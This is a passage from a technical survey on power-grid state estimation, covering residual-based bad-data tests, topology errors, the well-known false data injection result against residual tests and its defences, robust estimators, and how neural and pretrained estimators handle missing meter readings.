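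Residual tests also have difficulty with errors concentrated in a few places. Jolotia and Pareek biased every reading at six randomly chosen buses, and on the lines connected to them, by eight standard deviations. Even with both residual tests running, the angle error of WLS was 2.5 to 12.7 times its value without the bias, depending on the grid. The direction of each bias was random, so the false readings were not designed to be consistent with one another.

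### Wrong line data

The residual tests compare readings with a model and treat any disagreement as an error in the readings. If the model is wrong, the tests can remove correct readings.

Suppose that line 2–3 has tripped but the control centre's model still shows it in service, similar to what happened with the 345-kilovolt line in 2003. All the power for bus 3 now arrives over line 1–3. The meters correctly report 0 for P12, 0.30 for P13, 0 for P23 and 0 for the injection. WLS, using the old model, returns −0.10 and −0.20 with J = 300. The normalised residuals are 12.2, 17.3, 12.2 and 0, so the program removes P13, the only reading that shows the load at bus 3. The three remaining readings are all zero and exactly match a grid with no power flow, so the second solution passes both tests even though bus 3 is still consuming 0.30.

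If P12 and P13 were the only two meters, both would be critical, so there would be no alarm and the estimator would report a flow of 0.30 on line 2–3, which is out of service. A wrong status can also go unnoticed when the line carries almost no power, because the readings are nearly the same with or without it. This does little harm to the present estimate, but contingency analysis may then rely on a line that isn't available.

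### Coordinated false data

The errors in the examples so far escaped the tests by accident. Liu, Ning and Reiter studied the problem from an attacker's perspective in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011), the longer version of their 2009 paper. They note that engineers already knew of undetectable topology errors, citing Wu and Liu (1989). Their own result concerns deliberate changes to the readings in the DC model.

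They proved that a falsification of the form a = Hc leaves the residuals unchanged, where a is the list of changes to the readings and c is any change to the state. If the state changed by c, the readings of perfect meters would change by Hc, so the false readings are what the same meters, with the same noise, would have reported in that state. WLS returns x̂ + c instead of its original estimate x̂, and the residuals are z + Hc − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂, the same as before. Both tests use only the residuals, so their results do not change. The proof assumes that the attacker knows H, meaning the current connections and line properties, and can alter every reading that the change in state would affect.

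These conditions are hard to meet, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Grid connections change with maintenance and outages, control centres normally keep them confidential, and many meters are in protected substations. Experienced operators might also notice that something is wrong. But the result does show that neither a better threshold nor a more careful search through the residuals would solve the problem.

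The nonlinear equations of a real grid do not necessarily expose such data, a question the 2009 result left open. A paper by Sandberg and colleagues had extended the question to the nonlinear model by 2010, and *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (Falas, Asprou and colleagues, 2026) treats it as established that falsified readings can satisfy the nonlinear equations and stay within the limits of residual tests. False readings calculated from the DC approximation, however, fit the nonlinear equations only roughly, so Liu and colleagues expected them to have less effect on large grids.

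Protecting some of the meters is a more fundamental defence. If the protected readings alone make the grid observable, every change of state would alter at least one of them, so no falsification of the form Hc is possible. The observability methods of the previous section can check whether a given set of protected readings is sufficient. *Towards Adversarial-Resilient Deep Neural Networks for False Data Injection Attack Detection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a proof that protecting enough measurements secures the grid against this kind of falsification. It adds that PMUs make such falsification harder, but that these defences need extra equipment or labour. It also cites later papers in which the attacker has incomplete knowledge of H, so keeping the grid model secret is a weaker protection than securing the meters.

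### Robust estimators

WLS is sensitive to ordinary gross errors because it squares the residuals, so a residual of ten standard deviations counts a hundred times as much as a residual of one. Classical robust estimators reduce the influence of large residuals while they solve, instead of solving first and testing afterwards. Merrill and Schweppe proposed a robust estimator for power grids in 1971, about two years after Schweppe introduced state estimation to the field.

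The least absolute value (LAV) estimator minimises the sum of |rᵢ|/σᵢ. Its solution usually fits as many readings exactly as there are unknowns, and leaves any disagreement in the residuals of the others. With P12 at 0.20 in the four-meter grid, the LAV solution is −0.10 and −0.20, which matches the true state exactly. Its absolute residuals sum to 0.10, all of it at P12, compared with 0.133 for the WLS solution. LAV has a statistical justification if the errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the bell curve. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* (2025) reports that LAV is more robust than WLS in practice even when the errors don't follow that distribution.

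Huber's estimator squares small residuals, as WLS does, but counts large ones in proportion to their size. In the same example, with the usual changeover at 1.34 standard deviations, both angles are off by 0.007, about the size of the normal noise, instead of 0.033. That changeover point keeps 95% of the statistical efficiency of WLS when there are no bad data. An equivalent formulation includes a possible gross error for every reading and adds a penalty for each nonzero error, so that the program finds the state and the bad readings together.

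Kekatos and Giannakis compared the methods in 1,000 simulated runs on a 14-bus grid with 46 PMU measurements. They created bad data by multiplying selected measurements by 1.2. The errors below are distances between the true and estimated states, taken over the whole list of voltages:

| Bad data | Plain WLS | WLS with removal of bad readings | Huber | WLS told which readings to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
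| None | 0.0278 | 0.0286 | 0.0281 | 0.0278 |
| One line current | 0.0318 | 0.0331 | 0.0322 | 0.0313 |
| One line current, one bus voltage | 0.1431 | 0.0404 | 0.0390 | 0.0336 |
| Two line currents, one bus voltage | 0.1434 | 0.0407 | 0.0390 | 0.0367 |

With the wrong voltage, plain WLS is more than three times worse than either Huber's estimator or the removal test, which differ much less from each other. An experiment with bad data that uses plain WLS as its only classical comparison can therefore greatly understate how well classical estimation performs. On clean data, the removal test is slightly worse than plain WLS, perhaps because it occasionally discards a healthy reading.

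Aghamolki and colleagues found a far larger advantage for a Huber-type method when 10% of the power readings were 20% too high. On a 118-bus grid, its angle RMSE was about 1/36 that of WLS with the largest-normalised-residual test, but it took 45 seconds instead of 3.5. Part of the gain may come from its new way of solving the nonlinear equations. The result also depends on the penalty. In a three-bus test, the method identified five bad readings at one penalty value and none at ten times that value.

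Leverage points weaken these estimators too. In the example with the short line, rejecting the wrong P12 reading would leave a disagreement of 0.10 at that meter, while moving θ₂ to fit it exactly would leave a disagreement of only 0.01 at the other meters, so LAV fits the wrong reading. Chapman explains that this problem held back robust estimation for years, because the comparisons of the 1980s contained bad data at leverage points and the robust methods converged slowly or not at all.

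In the 1990s, researchers began to find leverage points in advance and limit their influence. *Robustification of the least absolute value estimator by means of projection statistics* scores each measurement by how far its weighted row in H lies from the bulk of the others. The Schweppe-type Huber estimator uses such scores to give leverage points less weight. The method in *Leverage Point Identification Method* (2020) found all the leverage points in its simulations and outperformed projection statistics. For grids measured only by PMUs, rescaling the equations can remove the leverage effect from LAV, according to work reviewed in *Robust and Scalable Power System State Estimation via Composite Optimization* (2017).

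Chapman installed the Schweppe-type estimator in the control centre of EEF, a utility whose main network had 33 substations and 540 kilometres of 60-kilovolt lines. The estimator replaced the utility's WLS program. In tests before installation, it converged in three iterations, even while rejecting gross errors.

Robust estimators still need enough correct readings near the wrong ones. Without the injection meter, LAV has three equally good corner solutions for the P12 error, one for each meter that might be wrong. With the wrong scale factor at bus 1, LAV returns −0.15 and −0.30 and rejects the correct P23 reading, as the removal test does. The least median of squares estimator, which ignores the readings that fit worst, can in theory tolerate a large share of bad data. But Chapman describes a tuning problem in which a setting that suits well-metered areas may fail to reject bad data in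 sparsely metered ones, and vice versa. Coordinated false data of the form Hc defeat all these estimators, because the false state fits the altered readings as well as the true state fit the original ones.

Results also depend on the software. In Jolotia and Pareek's test with six biased buses, the Huber and Schweppe-type estimators in pandapower returned an answer for at most one of 100 snapshots, while LAV did so for 97 to 100. Given the three iterations at EEF, those failures may be due more to the implementation, or to the severity of the test, than to the estimators themselves.

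## How learned estimators turn readings into a state

A learned estimator is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program changes the weights until the formula's outputs come close to the known states in a set of examples. The weights then stay fixed, and the estimator computes each new state by putting the current readings into the formula. WLS instead solves a new problem for every set of readings, so it can leave out a reading that didn't arrive. A learned estimator needs some way to represent a missing reading, and designs do this differently.

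### Feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network takes a fixed list of readings in a set order. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple nonlinear function, such as setting negative values to zero. The last layer returns the voltages at all buses. Training minimises the mean squared difference between these voltages and the states in the training examples. *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability* describes a version of this training that uses historical data. The inputs are the readings that were available in real time, and the states are WLS estimates calculated after the slower smart-meter data arrived.

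The three-bus grid shows what such a network learns. With the DC approximation, the WLS solution is a weighted sum of the readings, so a single layer without a nonlinear function can reproduce it. After training on enough WLS solutions with all four meters working, the network would contain these formulas:

θ₂ = (−P12 − P13 + injection) / 3

θ₃ = (−P12 − 2 × P13 − P23) / 3

The original readings give −0.10 and −0.20, as they should. If P13 doesn't arrive, the formulas still need a number in its place, and the result depends on which number the software inserts:

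| Treatment of the missing P13 reading | θ₂ | θ₃ |
|---|---|---|
| WLS without the reading | −0.100 | −0.200 |
| Trained network, zero inserted | −0.033 | −0.067 |
| Trained network, training average of 0.15 inserted | −0.083 | −0.167 |
| Second network, trained without P13 | −0.100 | −0.200 |

WLS is correct here because it changes the weights of the other readings when P13 drops out. The trained network can't do that. A second network works, but an operator would need either one for every combination of missing meters or time to train a new one after a failure. Moshtagh, Azimian and colleagues (2025) note in *Topology-Aware Graph Neural Network-based State Estimation for PMU-Unobservable Power Systems* that a single PMU failure may require training from scratch.

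Another option is to add a mask to the input, a flag that marks each reading as present or absent. Without it, the network can't distinguish an inserted zero from a meter that really reads zero, like the injection meter at bus 2. In a single linear layer, the flag can only add a constant, which amounts to inserting an average. With more layers, the network can learn to combine the remaining readings differently if the training examples contain gaps. *Dynamic State Estimation from Sparse PMUs via Physics-Informed Graph Neural Operators* (2026), which estimates the changing state of generators, sets both the inputs and the mask to zero for a generator without measurements. In half of the training examples from its larger test grids, it also hides one measured generator so that the network learns to infer it from the others.

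A plain feed-forward network has no input for how the grid is connected, which changes often. In half-hourly records from a utility in the eastern United States, Moshtagh's team found that the number of lines and transformers in service changed by an average of about two between records.

### Unrolled solvers

Yang, Sadeghi and colleagues (2020), in *Gauss-Newton Unrolled Neural Networks and Data-driven Priors for Regularized PSSE with Robustness*, built a network out of the steps of a classical solver. They started from a least-squares problem with an extra term:

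‖z − h(v)‖² + λ‖v − D(v)‖²

Here v is the list of voltages, D is a neural network that turns a rough state into a more typical one, and λ sets how much the second term counts. The solver linearises h and repeats two steps:

uᵢ = D(vᵢ)

vᵢ₊₁ = Aᵢz + Bᵢuᵢ + bᵢ

An exact solver recalculates the matrices A and B and the vector b in each round from the partial derivatives of h. "Unrolling" means fixing the number of rounds, turning each round into a layer of a network, and learning A, B and b from examples. The trained network does not invert any matrices, but its output no longer exactly minimises the original expression.

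The extra term provides a state even where the readings don't. Suppose the three-bus grid has only the two meters on line 1–2, and D returns −0.17 for θ₃. The exact solver then also returns −0.17 for θ₃, however small λ is, just as WLS returns the value of a pseudo-measurement that no other reading contradicts. After unrolling, however, each A has one column per reading, so the list of readings is fixed, and the estimator again needs a number in place of any reading that is suddenly lost.

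### Graphs with a node for each reading

A graph neural network (GNN) passes information along the edges of a graph. In the most direct version for a power grid, the nodes are buses and the edges are lines and transformers. Each bus then has its own short list of inputs, and empty positions in that list are still a problem, though a smaller one.

Moshtagh's team fills in missing inputs with probability distributions instead of single numbers. Each distribution is a mixture of bell curves, which the program first fits to historical SCADA data and then adjusts during training. The first layer calculates its average output over the distribution, so the uncertainty of a missing value affects the result. For example, if a layer sets negative values to zero, a known input of 0 produces 0, but an uncertain input with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 produces an average of 0.04. The distribution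 for a given bus is the same at every moment, and the network has to combine it with current readings from PMUs elsewhere.

*Graph Neural Networks on Factor Graphs* (Kundacina, Cosovic and colleagues, 2023) avoids empty positions by giving each reading its own node. Each variable node in the graph represents one unknown, such as the angle at a bus. Each factor node represents one reading and contains its value and variance. An edge connects a factor node to each unknown in that reading's equation, so the edges match the nonzero entries of H. In the three-bus grid, P12 connects only to θ₂, P13 connects only to θ₃, and P23 and the injection meter connect to both.

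Every node has an embedding, a list of 64 numbers that the network revises layer by layer. A factor node's embedding starts from the reading and its variance. A variable node has no reading, so its embedding starts from its index number in binary form, which lets the network distinguish it from other nodes with similar surroundings. In one layer, the following happens at θ₂:

1. **Message.** For each edge into θ₂, a small neural network takes the embeddings at both ends and calculates a message, which is another list of numbers. θ₂ receives messages from P12, P23 and the injection meter.
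2. **Aggregate.** A second network gives each neighbour a score e, also based on the two embeddings. The program converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, using exp(e) divided by the sum of exp(e) over all neighbours, and takes the weighted sum of the messages. If the scores were 1, 0 and 0, the weights would be 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.
3. **Update.** A third network calculates the new embedding of θ₂ from the combined message and the old embedding.

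The other nodes do the same, with one set of weights for factor nodes and another for variable nodes. After the last layer, a small network converts each variable node's embedding into an estimate. Training minimises the mean squared difference between these estimates and WLS solutions. *Distributed Nonlinear State Estimation in Electric Power Systems using Graph Neural Networks* (Kundacina, Cosovic and colleagues, 2022) uses the same design with four layers for a mixture of SCADA and PMU readings, and takes its training states from a nonlinear WLS solver.

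If the P23 reading doesn't arrive, the program deletes its node and doesn't substitute a made-up value. θ₂ then receives two messages instead of three, and the weights in the example become 0.73 and 0.27. The remaining readings count for more, as they do in WLS, but WLS derives the new weights from the physical equations, while the GNN relies on what it learned in training. In the 2023 experiments on a 30-bus grid, the PMUs were in the same places in all the training examples, so nodes were deleted only in the tests.

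Every node of the same kind uses the same small networks, so the design has only about 50,000 weights for grids of 30 to 2,000 buses. The feed-forward network in the same comparison has 316,000 weights for 30 buses and 1.77 billion for 2,000.

### Extra edges between unknowns

Deleting a factor node can split the graph if that node was the only connection between two parts. The 2022 paper gives the example of two buses, each with a voltage meter, joined by a line with two more meters. If both line readings are lost, the graph splits and no messages pass between the buses, although the line is still there.

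Kundacina's team adds a direct edge between any two variable nodes that would share a factor node if all readings were present. These edges stay in place when readings are lost, and a separate neural network computes the messages sent along them.

The difference is clearest for an unknown that loses all its readings. Suppose P12 is the only reading left on the three-bus grid. Without the extra edge, no information reaches θ₃, and its embedding depends only on its index number. The network would return the same θ₃ for every value of P12, and at best that would be the average θ₃ from training. With the edge, information from P12 reaches θ₃ through θ₂, so the network can learn how the two angles usually vary together. The edge doesn't replace the lost measurement, because P12 still doesn't determine θ₃.

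The graph also has to match the actual grid. A GNN accepts a changed set of connections without retraining, which its proponents count as an advantage over feed-forward networks. But its weights still come from the old graphs, and Kumar, Jhari and colleagues (2026) warn in *IP-GNO* that a single switching action can silently invalidate a trained GNN. They include the electrical properties of each line in the messages, so that a network trained on a 33-bus feeder can run on feeders of up to 2,522 buses. However, the network's inputs are the power injections at the buses, so it is closer to a fast power-flow program than to an estimator that works from scattered meters.

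### Physical equations in the training loss

A network that learns only to match example states may return voltages that disagree with the power flows. Physics-informed networks add a penalty for this to the training loss, the quantity that training minimises. *Physics-Informed Deep Neural Network Method for Limited Observability State Estimation* (2019) uses

L = ‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖s − s(v̂)‖²

where v is the true list of voltages, v̂ the network's estimate, s the list of powers at the buses and s(v̂) the powers that the estimate implies. *Robust Power System State Estimation using Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) also combines a data term with a weighted physics term.

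Suppose that, during training, a network returns −0.10 and −0.17 for the three-bus grid instead of −0.10 and −0.20. The first term is 0.0009. The estimate implies injections of 0.27, −0.03 and −0.24 at the three buses, when the correct values are 0.30, 0 and −0.30, so the second term is 0.0054 times λ. The penalty increases the loss for this error, so training adjusts the weights towards estimates that fit the grid's equations.

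In the 2019 design, the penalty includes the powers at all buses, while the network receives only some of them as input. The program can calculate the penalty in training because the examples are complete, but it doesn't calculate it in operation. *Hard-Constrained Probabilistic Factor Graph Neural Network for Distribution System State Estimation* therefore argues that a penalty encourages physical consistency but doesn't guarantee it for a new set of readings.

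Increasing λ doesn't necessarily help. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* tested a convolutional network, which slides the same small set of weights along its inputs, on a 39-bus grid. When λ was raised from 0.1 to 10, the squared error of the state rose from 0.0022 to 0.0125, while the measure of the residuals stayed between 0.74 and 0.76.

Some networks learn from physical equations instead of example states. According to Jolotia and Pareek, one such design, DSS², learns by minimising violations of the power-flow equations, without using true states. It therefore needs no reliable record of past states, but its training still depends on a correct grid model.

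### Networks with a solver inside

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 keep a classical estimator and run it on every set of readings. In *End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning*, a feed-forward network uses the real-time readings to predict the smart-meter readings that will arrive too late. WLS then fits a state to the real-time and predicted readings.

Earlier networks of this kind learned to predict the late readings as accurately as possible, although an error in one reading may affect the state much more than an error in another. The 2026 design also measures the error in the final state and uses it to adjust the network. To do so, the program needs to know how much the WLS solution changes with each pseudo-measurement:

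∂x̂/∂z ≈ (JᵀWJ)⁻¹JᵀW

J is the matrix called H earlier, and W contains the measurement weights. For the three-bus grid, the sensitivities are the coefficients in the feed-forward formulas. If P13 were a pseudo-measurement with the same weight as the real readings, a value 0.03 too low would make θ₂ off by 0.01 and θ₃ by 0.02. Training uses these sensitivities to determine which predictions need the most correction.

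A parameter γ sets the balance between the two training goals, from only the accuracy of the pseudo-measurements at 0 to only the accuracy of the final state at 1. At 1, the network may return values that no real meter would show, as long as WLS turns them into an accurate state estimate. The design is well suited to permanent gaps, but the network still needs a fixed list of real-time readings as input, so losing one causes the same problem as in any other feed-forward network.

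*Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* embeds a version of the least absolute value (LAV) estimator in a neural network. The network learns a weight for each meter, and additional trained layers convert the estimator's result into voltages. These weights are fixed after training, so they reflect how useful each meter was in the training examples and can't respond to a fault that starts later.

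On a 9-bus grid, the paper reports a residual measure of 0.000002 for this network and 0.153 for a conventional LAV solver. Despite its smaller residuals, the network estimated the state less accurately, with a squared error of 0.00086 compared with the solver's 0.00024. The true LAV solution has the smallest possible absolute residuals for the same readings and weights, so the network's lower residual measure probably comes from its learned weights or from the relaxed version of the physical equations that the embedded solver uses.

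The hard-constrained factor-graph network first uses a GNN to produce a provisional state with its uncertainty. An embedded solver then adjusts that state to fit the readings while enforcing exact power balance at buses with no load or generation. Bus 2 in the three-bus grid is such a bus, so θ₃ must be exactly twice θ₂. This constraint rules out impossible states, but it does not rule out the wrong angles −0.15 and −0.30 from the scale-factor example, because they satisfy the equation as well as the true angles do.

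### Pretrained models

The designs so far usually learn one task on one grid. In *MxGPS*, Papaioannou, Tsantilas and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on six test grids at a time to reconstruct a randomly hidden half of the values at the buses. They then trained it on state estimation and power-flow calculation together, with small penalties for violating power balance and voltage limits.

When a value is missing, the model receives a mask token instead, a list of numbers learned in training to mark the gap. For state estimation, Papaioannou's team added noise to the bus values and dropped 20% of them at random throughout training. The remaining values still include more than many real control rooms would have, because conventional SCADA meters don't measure voltage angles. The model also receives power flows for the lines, but the paper describes noise and gaps only for the bus values.

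Jolotia and Pareek use two existing models, TabPFN and TabICL, without training them on grid data. Both models learned from artificial tables how to predict one column from the others. The user supplies a table of 500 past snapshots of the grid, with a column for each meter and columns for the WLS estimates made at the time. The current readings form a new row, which the model completes by predicting the voltage magnitude at each bus and the angle difference across each line, one column at a time. A short least-squares calculation then converts the differences into angles, and this is the only step that uses the grid's connections.

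If a meter fails, the program removes its column from the new snapshot and the 500 past ones. The model then bases its prediction on the remaining meters, so there is no need to fill in the missing reading or retrain the model. But the past snapshots must come from the grid's current configuration. In tests with reconfigured feeders, Jolotia and Pareek supplied 500 snapshots with estimates for each new configuration. A control room wouldn't have these just after a switch opened.

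### Current readings and past patterns

All of these designs combine the current readings with patterns from the training data or stored snapshots. This lets them estimate the state of a bus that has no meters, but it also means the same readings can produce a good or bad estimate, depending on whether the patterns still hold.

Suppose P12 is the only working meter on the three-bus grid, and bus 2 had no load in any training example. In those examples, θ₃ was always twice θ₂, so the network learns θ₃ = −2 × P12. When P12 reads 0.10, the network correctly returns θ₃ = −0.20, which WLS couldn't do without a forecast.

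One day bus 2 consumes 0.15 and bus 3 consumes nothing. P12 again reads 0.10, but the true θ₃ is now −0.05. The network still returns −0.20. The estimate matches the only reading exactly in both situations, so the residual doesn't reveal the change. If the training examples had been split equally between the two situations, a network trained on squared error would return the average, −0.125, which is wrong in both.

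Jolotia and Pareek's results suggest that much of the information can come from the stored snapshots. They fitted ridge regression, a simple linear method, to the same 500 snapshots. Its voltage error was at most 1.6 times that of the pretrained models, and its angle error was lower than theirs on the two smaller grids. With only 50 snapshots, the pretrained model TabPFN did much better than ridge regression, so pretraining matters most when there are few snapshots.

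In extreme cases, the readings hardly affect the estimate. Three of the models that Papaioannou's team trained for comparison returned nearly the average voltage whatever the true voltage was. When the true voltage rose by 0.010 per unit, their estimates typically rose by less than 0.001. Their mean absolute error was only about 0.020 per unit, because voltages stay within a narrow range.

### An answer in every case

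Weighted least squares (WLS) may fail to return a solution when readings are missing, but then the operator at least knows that something is wrong. Most learned estimators only evaluate a formula, so they return a complete state for any input of the right form. The 2022 factor-graph network returned one even with 95% of the readings removed.

These estimators also skip the two checks that accompany classical estimation. They don't test the rank of H, so the output doesn't distinguish buses that the readings determine from buses whose values come mostly from training, and they don't calculate residuals. A separate program could calculate residuals from the estimated state and a grid model, but the network hasn't adjusted the state to make them small.

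Designs with an embedded WLS solver provide residuals. However, the pseudo-measurements complete the set of equations, so a rank test on the full set would pass even if the real readings left half the grid undetermined. To detect this, the operator would have to repeat the test with the real readings alone. A pseudo-measurement that is the only information about a bus is critical, so the operator can't use its residual to detect a bad prediction.

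### Errors in the training states

A network trained on WLS solutions learns to reproduce WLS, including its errors. Kundacina's team calculated the training states from the same noisy readings that the network received. Even a network that matched every training state would therefore be no more accurate than WLS on such readings.

Random errors can partly cancel out when an estimator draws on many past states. With all meters working, Jolotia and Pareek's estimator had voltage errors 0.69 to 1.05 times those of weighted least squares (WLS), although its stored states were themselves WLS estimates. Its angle errors were 1.46 to 2.03 times those of WLS.

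Systematic errors don't cancel out. If the wrong scale factor at bus 1 had been used throughout the recorded history, every stored state would have angles 50% too large, and the network would learn that error. Tests on other snapshots from that history would still show excellent accuracy, because those snapshots contain the same error.

*Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* suggests cleaning historical data with slower bad-data processing and manual checks before training on it. Simulated examples don't need this cleaning, but they carry over any errors in the grid model used to generate them.

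A history of WLS solutions also leaves out the moments when WLS found no solution, which may be when a learned estimator would be most useful. When Jolotia and Pareek compared their method with DSS² on two distribution grids, WLS converged on only 227 of the 500 snapshots they needed. They instead used the true states from the simulation, which a utility would not have.

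## What learned estimators return when measurements are missing

When readings are missing, a learned estimator still returns a complete state. It uses its training examples or stored snapshots to fill in whatever the remaining readings don't determine. The filled-in values are accurate only if the unmetered buses follow the metered ones closely and the grid is in a condition similar to those in the examples.

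Some experiments remove readings from a well-metered grid to imitate a failure, while others study grids that never have enough live readings. In nearly all of them, the estimator receives a list of the missing readings. Such a list isn't always available in a real failure, because a faulty device may send a zero or repeat an old value instead of sending nothing.

### The historical average as a baseline

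If no readings arrive, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of each bus's past states. This requires no meters or neural network, so a learned estimator is useful only if it is more accurate than the average.

For an estimator that returns the average state among all situations with the same readings, the following equation holds:

Var(x) = E[(x − x̂)²] + Var(x̂)

Here x is the true value at a bus, such as its voltage angle, and x̂ is the estimate. The left side is the mean squared error of the historical average. The first term on the right is the mean squared error of the estimator, and the second is the variance of its estimates. As readings disappear, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the estimates move closer to the historical average.

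Suppose buses 2 and 3 of the three-bus grid each have a load that averages 0.15 and varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.03. Suppose also that only the injection meter at bus 2 still works, and that it is exact. The best possible estimate of θ₃ then has a typical error of 0.020 radians. Always returning the average of θ₃, −0.15, gives a typical error of 0.022, so the remaining meter reduces the error by only about a tenth.

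Now suppose the load at bus 3 doubles to 0.30 while bus 2 stays at 0.15. The true θ₃ is −0.25, but the estimator returns −0.15, which is five times its typical error. The only reading is normal, so nothing in the input indicates a problem. A test set drawn from the same conditions as the training set would contain almost no cases like this, so its average error would not reveal the weakness.

Learned estimators can return nearly the average voltage even when most bus values are present. Three of the models that Papaioannou's team trained for comparison with MxGPS did this when only 20% of the values were missing.

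### Random loss of meters

Jolotia and Pareek report the historical average alongside WLS and their pretrained models, which makes their meter-loss tests unusually informative. They used transmission grids of 30 and 118 buses and a radial distribution feeder of 33 buses. Loads varied around their nominal values with a standard deviation of 30%. The meters recorded voltage magnitudes, injections and line flows, but no angles. The main results were:

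| Meters removed | WLS | Pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Solved all 100 snapshots | Error 11 to 57 times smaller than that of the historical average |
| 25% of all meters, at random | Solved all 100 snapshots on the 30- and 118-bus grids | Returned a complete state |
| 50% or more, at random | No estimate on the 30- and 118-bus grids | Returned a complete state |
| 95%, at random | No estimate on the 30- and 118-bus grids | Error 1.3 to 4.0 times smaller than that of the historical average |
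| All meters at one bus of the 33-bus feeder, and on its lines | Angle error larger than that of the historical average | Angle error at most 4.4 times its value with all meters, even with eight buses unmetered |

The 118-bus grid still had more readings than unknowns with half its meters gone, but only about 36 readings with 95% gone. From these, the pretrained models produced an error 75% lower than the historical average's in one case (4.0 times smaller), but only 23% lower in another (1.3 times smaller). Their error was at least 2.75 times what it had been with all meters.

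Losing only one type of meter increased errors much less, because H kept full rank. On the 118-bus grid, removing 95% of the flow meters raised the angle error of WLS 7.7-fold, to 0.249 degrees. Removing 95% of the injection meters raised it only 1.6-fold, to 0.051 degrees, and removing 90% of the voltage meters changed it by at most 5%. The pretrained models were less sensitive, and their angle error varied by no more than 0.006 degrees as injection meters were removed.

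The pretrained models are less sensitive to lost measurements than WLS, but they are also less accurate when all meters work. Their angle error on the 118-bus grid is then 1.46 to 2.03 times that of WLS, or roughly 0.047 to 0.066 degrees. WLS with only 5% of its injection meters was about as accurate as the pretrained models with every meter working.

The comparison at 50% and below is also somewhat unfair to classical estimation. Control-centre software would identify the observable islands and fill the gaps with pseudo-measurements, possibly from the same historical data, but Jolotia and Pareek ran WLS without pseudo-measurements. The "no estimate" result therefore applies to the least-squares solver alone, and the test does not show how much better the pretrained models are than WLS with historical pseudo-measurements.

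Two other conditions favour the learned method. The 500 stored snapshots came from times when all meters worked, so they included complete past readings from the meters that later failed. The test snapshots came from the same load distribution as the stored ones, so the tests did not include unusual states like the doubled load at bus 3.

Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, was nearly as accurate as the pretrained models when it had the same 500 snapshots. With only 50 snapshots on the 118-bus grid, the pretrained model TabPFN had a voltage error 4.3 times smaller than ridge's and an angle error 7.3 times smaller. The pretrained models still needed some history. Their error fell by a factor of 2.4 to 22 when the number of snapshots rose from 10 to 100, and by a factor of at most 1.7 from 100 to 500.

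Ridge regression has to be refitted for each set of working meters. The pretrained models don't, but they take 2.4 to 3.9 seconds per estimate on the 118-bus grid. That may be fast enough for SCADA readings, but it is far too slow for PMUs.

Kundacina and colleagues had already tested random removal in 2022, when they removed between 0% and 95% of the readings, in steps of 5%, from the inputs of their factor-graph network. The 30-bus grid started with 122 readings for 60 unknowns and had about 6 readings left at 95% removal. The 118-bus grid started with 566 readings for 236 unknowns and had about 28 left. The network returned a state every time, with an error that grew as readings were removed, while the classical solver failed in many cases.

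With all readings present, the network's mean squared error was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ on the 30-bus grid and 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ on the 118-bus grid. When readings were missing, the error was much smaller on the larger grid. Kundacina's team suggests that the larger grid's greater variety of local connection patterns gave the network more to learn from. But the voltages on that grid may also have varied less, in which case falling back on typical values would produce smaller errors. The 2022 tests did not include a historical-average baseline, which could separate the two explanations.

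### Failed PMUs

The topology-aware network of Moshtagh and colleagues uses only PMU readings and replaces missing ones with probability distributions learned from past data. On a 118-bus grid with PMUs at the 11 highest-voltage buses, its mean angle error was 0.027 degrees. A least-squares estimator that used PMUs at 32 buses, the minimum for observability, had an error of 0.143 degrees. The network did better with fewer readings because it had also learned how the loads usually vary, and the test cases followed the same pattern.

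The team then switched off PMUs during operation and averaged the errors over different combinations, including all 55 possible pairs. The error rose with the first failure and then nearly levelled off. Results on a 2,000-bus grid were similar.

The error may have plateaued because the remaining PMUs provided nearly the same information as the lost ones. Another experiment supports this explanation, since networks with PMUs at 11 random buses and at 32 selected buses had the same angle error, 0.021 degrees. But the error could also have leveled off because the estimates were already close to typical values and couldn't get much worse. The study doesn't report the error of the historical average, so the plateau isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Averaging over combinations also hides the worst one, which would matter if a single communication fault disabled several PMUs.

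### Grids that never have enough live readings

Many distribution grids permanently lack some measurements, so a neural network can learn from examples that lack the same ones. *Power System Robust State Estimation As a Layer* tests this on eight grids of 9 to 1,354 buses. It compares its network, which has an embedded solver, with a convolutional network that has a physics penalty in its training loss. In the hardest case, only 80% of the voltage magnitudes and about 70% of the line flows needed for a spanning tree were available, or roughly three readings for every four unknowns.

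With too few readings, the embedded-solver network had smaller residuals than the convolutional network on seven of the eight grids, but a larger state error on seven of the eight. Its squared state error was 0.0015 on the 57-bus grid, compared with 0.0009 for the convolutional network, and 0.375 on the 136-bus grid, compared with 0.015. The paper's conclusion that the embedded solver performs better is therefore true of the residuals but not of the state. Small residuals are easy to achieve when readings are scarce, because many different states fit the available readings.

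If the paper measures voltages per unit and angles in radians, a squared error of 0.375 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.6. Voltages in a working grid don't vary that much, so the historical average would probably have been more accurate than the network's estimates. The paper describes the network's decline as graceful, but it doesn't compare the network with the historical average.

On six of the eight grids, the convolutional network's state error was smaller with incomplete readings than with complete ones. Extra readings can't reduce the accuracy of an estimator that uses them well, since it could ignore them. The paper suggests that the network overfitted the noise when the physics penalty included more of the noisy readings. If so, these results reflect training difficulties more than the value of the missing readings.

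*End-to-End Pseudo-Measurement Learning for State Estimation under Limited Observability* compares its end-to-end training with separately trained pseudo-measurements and with a network that predicts the state directly from the same live readings. In the sparsest case on the 30-bus grid, the live readings were three voltage magnitudes and two angles for 59 unknowns. Averaged over all metering layouts and load conditions, the RMSEs were:

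| Quantity | Direct prediction | WLS with separately trained pseudo-measurements | WLS with end-to-end training (best setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage magnitude, 30-bus grid | 0.0039 | 0.0016 | 0.0013 |
| Active power injection, 30-bus grid | 0.043 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Voltage magnitude, 33-bus grid | 0.0025 | 0.0019 | 0.0017 |
| Voltage angle, 33-bus grid | 0.0021 | 0.0027 | 0.0021 |
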